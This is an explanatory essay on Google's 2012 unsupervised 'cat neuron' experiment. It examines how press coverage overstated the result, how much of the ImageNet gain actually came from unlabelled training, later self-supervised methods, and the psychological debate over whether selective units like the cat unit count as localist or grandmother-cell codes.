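Other outlets soon repeated what Dean told the *Times*. Smithsonian's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* quotes him as saying that the team never told the network "This is a cat" during training, and that it "basically invented the concept of a cat." *Supercomputer Learns How to Recognize Cats* (Gelber, 2012), a report for the trade site HPCwire, gives the same quotation with one more sentence: "We probably have other ones that are side views of cats."

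By "other ones" Dean presumably meant other units. If so, he thought the famous unit responded to one view of a cat and other units responded to cats in profile. This is more cautious than the paper's conclusion that its units for faces, bodies and cats still respond when the subject is turned. But it was only a guess, since the team reported no test on side views of cats.

Ng told American public radio on 26 June that the team had looked for a unit that would "respond strongly only to a picture of a cat", and had found one that "consistently responds to pictures of cats" (transcript in Public Radio East's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats*, 2012). The cat unit's accuracy of about 75 per cent is too low for both to be true, so Ng was describing what the team had hoped to find more than what it had measured. Raising the threshold would make the unit respond to fewer pictures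 without cats, but it would also miss more cats.

He was more careful in describing the search. He told the interviewer that the team had not set out to find a cat, and that the network had surely learned "tons of other things". Cats were just one thing the team happened to look for. In a humorous Scientific American column, *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats*, Steve Mirsky used this remark to object to reports that researchers had taught a computer to recognise cats. His objection was fair, because "taught" suggests that somebody supplied the answers.

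Some reporters also confused two experiments. Clark, in *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, wrote for Wired UK that the network began to recognise cats "after being presented with a list of 20,000 different items". The list came from a separate experiment with labelled pictures, 15.8 per cent of which the network named correctly. It was not used in the three days of training that produced the cat unit. In a later book, *Google Brain*, Holloway wrote that the system recognised cats and "around 3,000 other objects". The number is probably 15.8 per cent of 20,000, or 3,160. But the percentage is of pictures, not kinds of object, and a network could reach it by doing well on a few hundred common categories and badly on the rest.

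Both the team and the press compared the network to a brain. In their post, Dean and Ng invited readers to think of it as a very small "newborn brain". BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* described computers "wired up like a brain", but said the researchers were reluctant to speculate about how closely the system resembled biology. Gelber reports that David Bader, a computing specialist at Georgia Tech, thought research of this kind might produce a full model of the human visual cortex by 2020. Bader called the network a roughly tenfold improvement over earlier efforts. According to *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, the visual cortex has a million times as many neurons and synapses as the network, so Bader's model would have needed six more improvements of that size.

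The team gave conflicting figures for the number of connections in the brain. Dean and Ng put the whole adult brain at around 100 trillion, which is 100,000 times the network's billion. The paper's figure implies that the visual cortex alone has ten times as many connections as Dean and Ng gave for the whole brain. Dean and Ng called their comparison "very rough", and both figures are best treated that way.

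### Whether the network had the concept of a cat

Dean's word "concept" also appears in the paper, where the team writes that the best unit "learns the concept of faces". The team also calls edges "low-level concepts" in its review of earlier research. In this usage, a concept is any feature that a network can detect, so finding a cat detector means, by definition, finding the concept of a cat. Newspaper readers could not have known this, and most would have taken the word in its ordinary sense.

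Philosophers usually hold that having a concept takes more than being able to sort things. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which requires that a thinker be able to combine concepts freely with one another. For example, if someone's thoughts that a cat is asleep and that a dog is hungry are made up of concepts, that person must also be able to think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep.

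The cat unit does not meet this condition. It gave one number for each image, and it was in the last layer, so no later layer took that number as input. Nothing in the network could combine "cat" with "asleep", or infer that something probably has claws because it is a cat.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake by the unit. Someone who takes a young fox for a cat has misapplied a concept, and can recognise this after a closer look. If the unit responds to a fox, we call it a false alarm only because the researchers chose the label "cat". With the label "small furry face", the same response would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, Jerry Fodor's name for the question of why a mental state means "cat" and not "cat or small fox". The 2012 test can't settle this for the unit, because it didn't compare cats with similar animals.

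Someone who has the concept of a cat also knows that the face seen from the front and the tail seen from behind belong to the same kind of animal. If Dean was right about the side views, the network had one unit for cats seen from the front and others for cats seen from the side, and the team reported no connection between them.

One could reply that Evans's condition is too strict. Babies and many animals sort things into kinds long before anyone can show that they combine ideas freely, and many psychologists credit them with concepts. By this weaker standard, a concept is an ability to treat different things as the same in some respect. The cat unit has a little of that ability, since it separated new cat portraits from random photographs fairly well. It would have been accurate to say that the network formed a feature that responds to cat faces, but "invented the concept of a cat" suggests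 more, including an ability to combine ideas freely.

### A welcome from psychology

Some psychologists also welcomed the result. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues had argued that the mind works less like a computer program with explicit rules than like a network whose connections change with experience. They called this approach parallel distributed processing, part of the wider movement known as connectionism. In their retrospective, *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) named the 2012 paper, along with work on speech and on sentences, among the "exciting breakthroughs" that had renewed interest in the approach.

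According to Rogers and McClelland, rule-based theories had to assume that much knowledge is innate, because a child could not search through the unlimited number of possible rule sets. They answer that people learn to read and count, although evolution can hardly have prepared them for either, so other abilities that seem to follow rules might be learned too. The result probably appealed to Rogers and McClelland because a network that forms a face unit from unlabelled pictures fits this argument, although its designers had built in local windows and pooling.

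Their account also suggests a standard for concepts that does not depend on rules. They note that many natural kinds share most of their properties with related kinds but have one or two unusual ones, such as the camel's hump. A good learning system should use what is shared and still cope with the exceptions. For cats, this would mean representing both what they have in common with dogs and foxes and what sets them apart, neither of which the 2012 experiment measured. The experiment's success was also awkward for this school, because Jeffrey Bowers used findings of this kind to argue against distributed coding.

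### Where the 70 per cent came from

Engineers valued the paper largely for its labelled experiment, which some journalists confused with the cat result. In this experiment, the network had to name the object in a picture from ImageNet, choosing from about 20,000 categories (22,000 in the preprint). Its accuracy was 15.8 per cent, more than 3,000 times better than chance, since a random guess would be right less than 0.005 per cent of the time.

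The team first trained the network without labels on YouTube stills and ImageNet pictures. It then added a classifier for each category on top of the highest layer. Each classifier used that layer's activations to distinguish its category from everything else. The team used labels to train these classifiers and then to adjust the weights of the whole network. It used half of the ImageNet pictures for training and the other half to measure accuracy.

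The team also ran the experiment without the unlabelled stage. The table compares both versions with the best earlier results, in per cent.

| | About 10,000 categories | About 20,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| Google network, labels only | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Google network, unlabelled training first | 19.2 | 15.8 |

On the larger task, accuracy rose from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent, the 70 per cent relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract. But the network reached 13.6 per cent when trained on labels alone, a relative improvement of 46 per cent. Two-thirds of the gain (4.3 of 6.5 percentage points) came from the network and its labelled training, and only a third (2.2 points) from the unlabelled pictures.

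Dean and Ng wrote in their post that the team achieved the 70 per cent improvement "by taking advantage of the vast amounts of unlabeled data available on the web". This is wrong for most of the gain. It is closer to the truth for the smaller task, where the network did slightly worse than the earlier record until the team added unlabelled training. The unlabelled pictures accounted for the whole improvement on that task, but it was only 15 per cent.

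Unlabelled training had a similar effect in both cases, raising accuracy by 16 per cent of its previous value on the larger task and by 19 per cent on the smaller one. The difference lay in the earlier records, which two groups had set using different methods. The 70 per cent figure therefore partly reflects a weak earlier result on the larger task.

The post also contrasts the vast unlabelled data with "a much more limited set of labeled data". The version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories had about 16 million pictures. Half of them were used for training, so there were about eight million labelled pictures (about 400 per category), nearly as many as the ten million YouTube stills. The unlabelled stage also included ImageNet pictures, so it is unclear how much of its benefit came from YouTube.

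Even so, the experiment showed engineers that features learned without labels improved a system that already had millions of labels, on one of the hardest recognition tasks of the time. The unit scores could not show this, because a unit can pick out faces without helping with a task that anyone cares about.

### Labels take over

The lead did not last long. In the autumn of 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet challenge with AlexNet, a network trained entirely on labelled pictures. They described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The challenge used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures, and a system was right if its five best guesses included the correct category. AlexNet was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

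Their paper also allows a fairly direct comparison with Google's network, because they tested a slightly enlarged AlexNet on the version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. Its first guess was right 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for Google's network. AlexNet had only about 60 million weights and trained on two graphics cards in less than a week.

This doesn't show that unlabelled training was useless. AlexNet was convolutional and used dropout, a technique to keep it from memorising the training pictures. The Google network had neither advantage. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they had left out unlabelled pretraining to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help. But their result showed that engineers with enough labels could do very well without it, and for several years most work on image recognition followed their example.

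Ng later acknowledged the misjudgement. In an interview with Le, *Andrew Ng with Quoc Le*, he said that almost everyone in the field may have "overestimated the short term impact of unsupervised learning", without realising that most of the early progress would come from labels. In his newsletter letter *Unsupervised Learning Ascendent*, he wrote that learning features from unlabelled data had "contributed only marginally to practical performance back then". The gains of 2.2 and 3.1 points in the ImageNet experiment were somewhat more than marginal, but his assessment fits what happened afterwards.

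In O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever offered a reason for the difference. Researchers know why supervised learning works, he said, whereas unsupervised learning "is mysterious". When a network trains with labels, lowering its error on pictures of cats makes it better at recognising cats. The Google network's training objective was not tied to any category in this way, and in the 2013 repetition, lowering the objective further did not make the units more selective.

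### The return of training without labels

Learning without labels returned to computer vision in the late 2010s, usually called self-supervised learning. In his letter, Ng welcomes the revival and credits it to larger computers, larger data sets and new algorithms such as contrastive predictive coding.

Contrastive methods train a network to compare pictures instead of rebuilding them. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), Ting Chen and colleagues at Google, including Hinton, made two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours. They trained a network to produce similar outputs for versions of the same picture and different outputs for versions of different pictures. Such a network can ignore exact positions and shades, which the 2012 network had to preserve to rebuild its input. A simple classifier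 using the learned features named 76.5 per cent of pictures correctly in the 1,000-category task, matching a standard network trained with labels, though Chen's network was much larger.

Reconstruction also returned in a harder form. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook hid three-quarters of each picture and trained a network to fill in the missing parts. The network can't do this by copying its input, so it has to predict what an object looks like from the part that remains.

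By 2025, researchers were training networks without labels at a far larger scale than in the 2012 experiment. Meta's DINOv3, a network with about seven billion weights, was trained on 1.7 billion images. Another Meta system from that year, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video, so it could use the continuity between frames, which the Google team's single stills lacked.

These systems confirm the 2012 paper's practical hope that features learned from unlabelled pictures can compete with those learned from labels. Their results provide little evidence about its best-known finding, the cat unit. Researchers normally judge these systems by training a classifier on the activations of many units together, so a system can score very well without any single unit that detects cats.

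### The paper's later standing

In 2022, ICML reconsidered the papers it had published ten years before, and its *Test of Time Award* (2022) lists the Google paper as one of two honourable mentions. The award went to Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov for a study of how an attacker can corrupt a classifier by planting misleading examples in its training data. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) says the prize recognises a paper with significant impact, and gives the committee's reasons for choosing the winner but not the honourable mentions.

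When Ng and Le look back, they mostly talk about scale. Le recalls in the interview that only more data and more computing power made a big difference in his early work. Ng writes in his letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, from the end of 2024, that he started Google Brain, the team behind the experiment, to use the company's computers for much larger networks. The idea was controversial, and around 2008 Yoshua Bengio had advised him to work on new algorithms instead. A diagram by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee convinced Ng by showing that several kinds of model became more accurate as they grew.

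The cat experiment is weaker evidence for scale than this history might suggest. Ng told public radio in 2012 that such a system does well on one computer, better on ten and better still on a hundred, but the paper doesn't report how the cat unit's performance changed with scale. In the 2013 repetition, the larger of two networks had the less selective units. Other work, much of it on language, showed that scale matters enormously. Ng points out that language is also where learning without labels succeeded commercially.

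A trade-press summary, OODA Loop's *Andrew Ng*, credits the "Cat Paper" with having "laid the groundwork for future advances in artificial intelligence". This is hard to defend for the learning method, which AlexNet did not use, and later label-free systems trained their networks towards different goals. The claim is more plausible for the team and its computing infrastructure. In August 2012, Vanhoucke's *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* answered the question of why anyone would build "a gigantic cat detector" by pointing to speech recognition on Android phones. Le, who had joined Google Brain as its first intern, later worked on machine translation with Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals. Their paper on turning one sequence of words into another won a Test of Time award in 2024 at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference.

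## Whether the cat unit was a localist unit

Rogers and McClelland welcomed the Google result as a success for networks that learn from experience. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argues that people may recognise a familiar word, face or object when a single neuron that stands for it fires strongly enough. Psychologists call such units localist, and Bowers has cited the Google paper as evidence that artificial networks learn them, a conclusion much less welcome to Rogers and McClelland's school. Whether the cat unit was localist depends on the definition, and on measurements that the Google team mostly did not publish.

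### Localist, distributed and sparse codes

The usual definitions of localist and distributed codes come from a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart. In a localist code, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Four units can therefore represent four animals in a localist code. In a distributed code that switches on two units for each animal, they can represent six, because there are six ways to choose two units from four. A cat might be units 1 and 2, and a dog units 1 and 3. But each unit is then on for three animals, so nobody can tell from one unit alone which animal is present.

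Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, point out that a code is localist only relative to some set of things. Their example is a 1981 model of reading that has one layer with a unit for each letter in each position and another with a unit for each word. The word "time" activates four letter units, each of which also responds to other words, so the letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words. Similarly, a cat unit could be localist for kinds of animal but only part of a distributed code for individual cats.

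A neural code is sparse if few of its neurons are active at once. Researchers measure this either as the share of neurons that respond to a typical stimulus or as the share of stimuli that a typical neuron responds to. The two shares are equal when averaged over all neurons and all stimuli. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) explain in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* that sparse does not mean selective. If 1 per cent of neurons fire for any one picture, but each of them also fires for hundreds of unrelated pictures, the code is sparse and distributed. If a large group of identical neurons fires only for one person, each neuron is very selective, but the code need not be sparse.

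A unit for a category also differs from a unit for an individual. In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, Coltheart reserves "grandmother cell" for a unit that responds to one particular object, such as your own car. He uses Konorski's term "gnostic unit" for a unit that responds to all cars, and he counts both as local. In a comment on a blog post, Coltheart objected to Bowers that "your grandmother" is not a category. Bowers replied that neurons can be selective at different levels, with the hand cells in monkeys sorting things more coarsely than the Jennifer Aniston neuron. For the cat unit, they disagree only about the name. In Coltheart's terms it could be at most a gnostic unit, but both men would call it localist if it was really dedicated to cats.

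### A loose test and a strict one

Under the criterion Bowers set out in *Psychological Review* in 2009, a neuron can respond to several things and still be localist, as long as it doesn't "code for" more than one. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) gives an example. A localist unit for the word DOG fires most strongly to DOG, but also fires, below some threshold, to LOG and FOG. When the unit passes the threshold, the system has identified the word as DOG.

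This is clear enough for printed words, because DOG is always the same input. But cats appear in thousands of different photographs, so "most strongly" could mean either that cats have the highest average activation or that they produce the highest individual activations. The threshold is also unclear. If every cat has to be above it and everything else below, the test is extremely strict. If it only has to separate them most of the time, Bowers's definition gives no figure for how often is enough.

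Bowers and three co-workers used the strict version in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). They called a unit localist only if every member of the category activated it more than any non-member did. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, turned this into a formula, which comes down to

gap = min(A) − max(not A)

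Here min(A) is the lowest activation for any member of category A, and max(not A) is the highest activation for anything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group required min(A) to exceed max(not A) by more than 0.05. If the lowest activation for a cat is 0.7 and the highest for anything else is 0.6, the gap is 0.1 and the unit passes. One photograph of a fox with an activation of 0.8 would change the gap to −0.1, and the unit would fail however well it did on all the other pictures.

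### From preferring cats to coding for cats

The argument that the Google network had a localist cat unit needs four claims:

1. The unit responds more strongly to cats than to any other kind of thing.
2. It therefore codes for cats.
3. It codes for nothing else.
4. The network identifies cats through it.

Recordings of activity are relevant to the first three claims, but they can't establish the last one, because they don't show how a network uses a unit's activation.

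Bowers's loose criterion requires a unit to respond more strongly to one category than to each of the others. The Google test showed a clear advantage for cats over random photographs, but so few of these showed similar animals that a unit that preferred dogs could have scored almost as well. The computed picture makes it plausible that the unit preferred cats to any other kind of thing, but this is untested.

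The cat unit fails the strict test, and so do the face and body units. The cat unit would pass if some threshold separated cats from everything else perfectly, but it misclassified about a quarter of its test images. The Google team tried only 20 thresholds per unit, so a perfect one could have fallen between two of them. In that case, each of the two neighbouring thresholds would still have produced at least 7,159 errors. The errors at the upper threshold would all be missed cats, and those at the lower one would all be false alarms, so more than 14,300 images, about half the test set, would have to lie within one twenty-first of the unit's range. This is possible in principle but not credible.

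Whether a unit that prefers cats also codes for cats is harder to assess, because Bowers, according to Plaut and McClelland, never defined "codes for". They suggest he must mean that a unit codes for something if the system keeps its knowledge of that thing there. In the 1981 model of reading, the knowledge that "time" is a word is in the connections of one unit, and without that unit the model no longer treats "time" as a word. On this definition, activations are only indirect evidence of what a unit codes for, since a unit could respond strongly to cats while holding none of the system's knowledge about them. A localist could answer that "codes for" just means "prefers". But then saying that a unit codes for cats adds nothing to saying that it prefers them, and a unit that slightly prefers cats to dogs would code for cats.

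### How many things a Jennifer Aniston neuron responds to

Testing alone can't show that a unit codes for only one thing, because no test includes every possible stimulus. Plaut and McClelland mention a neuron in a monkey's temporal lobe that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another, the only one of 850 neurons to do so. It may have responded to a feature that happened to be distinctive among those 27 faces. But a limited test can still support an estimate of how selective a unit is.

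Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), made one for the region where the Jennifer Aniston neuron was found. They asked what fraction a of all the things a person knows would make a typical neuron fire. For a neuron devoted to a single thing, a is 1 divided by the number of things the person knows. If a neuron sees S pictures and responds to r of them, the probability of that result is

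P(r | a) = C(S, r) · aʳ · (1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

where C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r pictures out of S. The researchers started by treating every value of a as equally likely and used the results to work out which values were more probable. For a single neuron that responds to one picture out of 88, the most probable value is 1/88, or 1.1 per cent. Most neurons responded to nothing, which lowers the estimate. The group therefore combined all the neurons recorded at the same time, and then averaged over 34 sessions with 11 patients and 1,425 recorded signals.

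With a strict definition of a response, the average estimate was 0.54 per cent. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different objects, so each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. A typical picture would activate about five million neurons in the region.

The session averages support Quian Quiroga's earlier argument against one object per neuron. A typical session had 42 recorded signals and 88 pictures. If each neuron stood for just one of 10,000 objects, and the pictures were chosen at random, the researchers should have found about 0.4 responsive neurons per session (42 × 88/10,000), but they found 7.9. At the estimated 0.54 per cent, they should have found 15.9, which suggests that the estimate is too high. Waydo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, because electrodes miss neurons that never fire and because the pictures showed things the patients knew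 well. They also mention that the neurons might signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, each neuron might respond to only one or a few of the things, perhaps hundreds, that the memory system was tracking at the time.

Bowers suggested in 2009 that the 50 to 150 things a neuron responds to might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that this confuses pictures with people. If a neuron responded to only one person, and that person made up 0.2 per cent of everything the neuron's owner knows, the owner would know only 500 things.

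A better defence is that a unit can respond weakly to related things and still be localist. In one model of word recognition, which has one unit for each of about 30,000 words, each unit responds to around 50 words but most strongly to its own. An estimate that counts every response above a threshold can't distinguish such a unit from one that takes part in 50 unrelated patterns. Telling them apart requires knowing how strong the other responses are and whether the things that cause them have anything in common.

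### Tulips and toast

Plaut and McClelland's main objection concerns what counts as one thing. They grant that a grandmother is one thing, but most objects that people recognise are ones they see only once. Their example is a piece of toast that they imagine Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. He could not have had a neuron for it beforehand, so he must have recognised it through a unit for toast in general. But toast varies by the bread, the toasting and whether there is Marmite on it. A localist can add units for some of these varieties, but there will always be a further difference that matters on some occasion and has no unit. If he gives every slice its own unit and lets all of them contribute to recognising the next slice, the code is no longer localist, because many units together represent that slice. In a distributed code, similar slices have overlapping patterns of activity.

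Bowers replied in the same journal, and quotes his reply in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, the blog post on which Coltheart commented. He argued that a localist theory needs only one unit for each class of familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise one tulip unit is enough, and the vividness of each flower may come from the other neurons active at every level of the visual system.

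In the post, Bowers treats the tulip example as an argument that the brain has too few neurons. He answers that argument well, but Plaut and McClelland were mainly asking where one class ends and the next begins. He concedes much on that question, because if neurons at other levels carry the differences between tulips, then a pattern over many neurons represents the individual flower, and only the category has its own unit.

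The same question is harder to answer for the cat unit. A person's words and behaviour show which things she treats as equivalent, and people choose the categories for a network trained with labels. The Google network had no such words or behaviour and was trained without labels, so it is unclear whether the unit represented cats, furry faces or, if Dean was right that other units handled side views, only cats seen from the front.

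Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, replied to Bowers that localist, distributed and grandmother-cell codes are points on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data. They recommended measuring sparseness instead, and added that the brain's codes may be more distributed in the first sensory areas and sparser in the higher ones. The cat unit was much less sparse than the neurons in the patients. On the assumptions used earlier, between 13 and 19 per cent of random photographs pushed it above its best threshold, at least 24 times the 0.54 per cent that Waydo and colleagues estimated. The comparison is rough, because the Google team chose its threshold for accuracy and Waydo's group chose its own to exclude random firing.

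In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that about 200 neurons in monkeys together coded for human faces, and many scientists took this to refute the idea of grandmother cells. Bowers objected that the monkeys did not know the faces, and that no localist theory predicts that a single neuron will code for a stranger's face. He and two colleagues repeated the objection in 2019 in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. The objection is fair, but it shows only that grandmother cells are still possible. Barwich argues that this is too weak a standard for a theory's success, and that grandmother cells have not met a higher one.

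### The Google paper as evidence

By 2017 Bowers thought that artificial networks could supply better evidence. As he described it, a long-standing claim of Rumelhart and McClelland's parallel distributed processing (PDP) approach was that all knowledge is distributed. But researchers kept finding selective units in deep networks, which descend from PDP models. He concluded in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* that these findings were refuting the theory.

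Bowers had previously found localist units in networks that had to keep several items in memory at once, which left open whether other networks learn them too. He now wrote that localist codes also appear in deep networks trained on one item at a time, citing only the 2013 version of the Google paper under Le's name (reference 28). He cited it again when he remarked that some researchers have called their selective units "grandmother cells".

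The first citation goes beyond what the paper supports, because the cat, face and body units fail the strict test and the Google team never made the comparisons that the looser test requires. The second is reasonable, because the team compared its units with a "grandmother neuron".

Even a perfect cat unit would not have refuted PDP as its founders understood it. Plaut and McClelland wrote in 2010 that the approach does not specify how many units are active for each thing, or how similar the things that activate a unit must be. The network learns whatever code suits its task. They expected sparser codes for tasks such as recognising faces, where similar inputs may need quite different outputs. Bowers replies that, by their own reasoning, if a network learns localist codes, those codes must have some advantage, which is a good argument wherever the codes really are localist.

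### The butterfly unit

Bowers was also among the researchers who then examined such claims most thoroughly. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) noted, citing Le, that some researchers had inferred grandmother cells from recognisable computed images, while others had relied on the strict localist test. Gale and colleagues asked whether different measures of selectivity agree.

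They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the responses of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers (hidden layers are those between the input and the final answer). Their best example is a unit that responded to monarch butterflies. The table shows its scores on several measures.

| Measure | What it calculates | Butterfly unit |
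|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the category | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | Difference between the average for the category and the average for everything else, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Hit rate in the top 60 | Share of the category found among the 60 most activating images | 0.05 |
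| Localist test | Whether every member is above every non-member | Fails |

Earlier researchers called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. This unit scored 0.98 because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies. But AlexNet had correctly classified 1,241 monarchs. The other 1,182 ranked lower, mixed in with other images, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. The Google paper's display of the top 48 images for each unit also doesn't show how the rest of the category ranked. It was an easier test too, because a third of the Google test images showed the category, compared with one in 580 here.

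The CCMAS score is also misleading because it can be high even when a unit responds strongly to many other things. The average activation for monarchs was 39.2, so with a score of 0.92, the average for all other images must have been about 1.6. That average was low because more than four-fifths of all the images had an activation of exactly zero, which outweighed tens of thousands of strong responses to other things.

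An informedness of 0.82 is high. Even so, Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the images above the best threshold were not monarchs. The two figures are compatible because monarchs made up only 0.17 per cent of the images. The 72 monarchs at zero must be misses, so the hit rate was at most 94.2 per cent, and an informedness of 0.82 then gives a false-alarm rate of at most 12.2 per cent. That is 12.2 per cent of 720,295 images, or about 88,000 false alarms, against 1,169 hits. On these numbers up to 98.7 per cent of the alarms were wrong, so "over 99 per cent" is slightly more than the paper's own counts allow, though the point stands. (In its results the paper calls this share the false-alarm rate, a name that its methods section gives to the share of non-members above the threshold.)

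No unit in the three layers passed the localist test. The closest was another monarch unit, but only 8 per cent of monarch images activated it more strongly than every non-monarch image did. Which units counted as selective also depended on the measure. In the last hidden layer, two-thirds of the units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9, and the unit with the highest CCMAS had a precision of 0.11.

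Some units seemed selective for several unrelated things. One scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common category among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans. If the researchers had tested it only on maypoles against random photographs, as the Google team did with cats, they could have reported a maypole unit. On average, a unit's CCMAS for its second-best category was almost as high as for its best.

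The butterfly unit was probably a much better detector than the cat unit, whose accuracy allows an informedness of 0.61 at most. If someone had tested the butterfly unit as Google tested the cat unit, with 35 per cent monarchs and the rest drawn from the other photographs, it would have been right about 90 per cent of the time or more, compared with 74.8 per cent for the cat unit. The group still refused to call it a monarch detector, and wrote that it responds to some unknown features that occur more often in monarchs than in other things.

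Gale and colleagues admit that how selective an "object detector" must be is a matter of terminology. They mention a moderate standard, which requires that a unit have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. The cat unit probably meets it on its own test set, with about 5,300 hits, 4,700 misses and 2,400 false alarms if its activations follow bell curves. It would fail in the earlier example, where one picture in a hundred showed a cat. Because the result depends on how many of the test pictures show cats, this standard is not much help in deciding what the unit codes for.

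They found much the same in newer networks. Other researchers had identified units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet as "bus detectors" if the image region that activated them overlapped by at least 4 per cent with the part showing a bus. Almost every bus activated these units, but so did many other things. For each unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most did not show a bus.

### What people see in computed images

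Bowers wrote in 2017 that a recognisable computed image of a unit suggests that the unit codes for something meaningful, which is consistent with localist coding. His examples included a unit whose computed images looked like lighthouses. One could draw the same inference from the cat picture.

In the 2020 study, the group tested this by computing 100 images for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet and showing each set to five or six people, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. Viewers answered yes 71 per cent of the time for the output units, which training had assigned to known categories, and about 21 per cent of the time for units in the two hidden layers tested. At least four-fifths of the viewers saw a common object for 59 per cent of the output units, but for only 3 to 4 per cent of the hidden ones.

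Even when people agreed about a hidden unit, they often named something other than the unit's top category. Their answer matched the category of the most activating photograph for 34 per cent of these units in one layer and 23 per cent in the other, compared with 95 per cent for output units. In one case everyone saw dogs and the top photograph showed a retriever, but the category with the highest CCMAS was computer monitors. The 34 per cent figure is based on only about 11 units, so it could easily be far off, but the difference from the output units is too large to be due to chance.

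These results don't transfer directly to the cat picture. AlexNet learned from labels, and the group used a second network to make its images look realistic, while the Google team constrained only the length of the image. The low share of recognisable images also matters less here, because the team had already picked out the cat unit with cat photographs. The poor match between what people saw and what activated a unit most is more relevant, because it makes a picture that everyone recognises as a cat only weak evidence that cats are the unit's top category. Such a picture is no evidence that the unit passes a localist test.

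### Where fully selective units did appear

Some artificial networks contain units that pass the strict test. Bowers and colleagues found many in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can hold earlier items while new ones arrive. One unit, for instance, responded more strongly to every word containing the letter j than to any word without it. Such units appeared when the network had to recall several words together, but not when it learned words one at a time.

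Bowers explains this by the superposition catastrophe, Christoph von der Malsburg's term for the ambiguity that can arise when distributed patterns are active together. In the earlier example of four units, a cat was units 1 and 2 and a dog units 1 and 3. Suppose a horse is units 3 and 4 and a cow units 2 and 4. A cat and a horse together switch on all four units, but so do a dog and a cow, so the pattern doesn't show which pair is present. Giving each animal its own unit avoids this ambiguity. Bowers suggests that parts of the cortex may contain very selective neurons because people also have to keep several things in mind at once.

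Localist codes can cope with new items, at least if they stand for parts that new items share with familiar ones. A common objection is that new items require distributed codes, in which a new item can share parts of its pattern with familiar ones. In the 2015 paper, Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 200 hidden units on lists of up to nine made-up words, drawn from 1,000 possible words of three sounds each. After training on 30 words, the network could recall lists of those 30 but failed badly on new ones. After training on 300, it also recalled new words very well, and the researchers found localist codes in this network.

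The Google network was under little of this pressure because it processed one still image at a time and kept nothing in memory. An image might show a cat and a sofa together, but each unit covered only its own region of the picture, so objects in different places mostly activated different units. If the superposition account fully explains why localist units form, there was no reason to expect any in this network, and the account correctly predicts that the cat unit would fail the strict test.

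But recurrence may not fully explain localist units, because in their 2018 study Gale and colleagues also found them in small networks without it. Each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros from one of ten classes. All members of a class shared a fixed block of 50 ones, and the rest was random. Usually up to 10 per cent of the hidden units were localist. Their number rose when the researchers randomly switched off most of the hidden units during training, which suggests that localist codes may protect against noise. It fell almost to zero when each class had its own output unit, as in AlexNet.

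The shared block was essential. As the researchers randomly changed more of its ones to zeros, the number of localist units fell, and at around 40 per cent none remained. Photographs of cats have no fixed block of identical pixels. Higher layers of a network may extract features that most cat portraits share, such as two eyes above a nose, but these also vary with lighting, pose and breed. The Google network had no output categories that might have suppressed localist units, so the 2018 results don't rule them out there, but they suggest that a cat category would have to be much more uniform than real photographs to produce a unit that passes the strict test.

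All these recurrent and feed-forward networks were tiny compared with Google's or AlexNet, and Gale and colleagues concede that size, rather than memory, might explain the difference. Other researchers have reported very selective units in larger recurrent networks trained on language, and one group called theirs grandmother cells. Researchers have also reported similar units in networks that generate images, where superposition is not a problem. As of 2020, Gale and colleagues had not applied their stricter measures to any of these.

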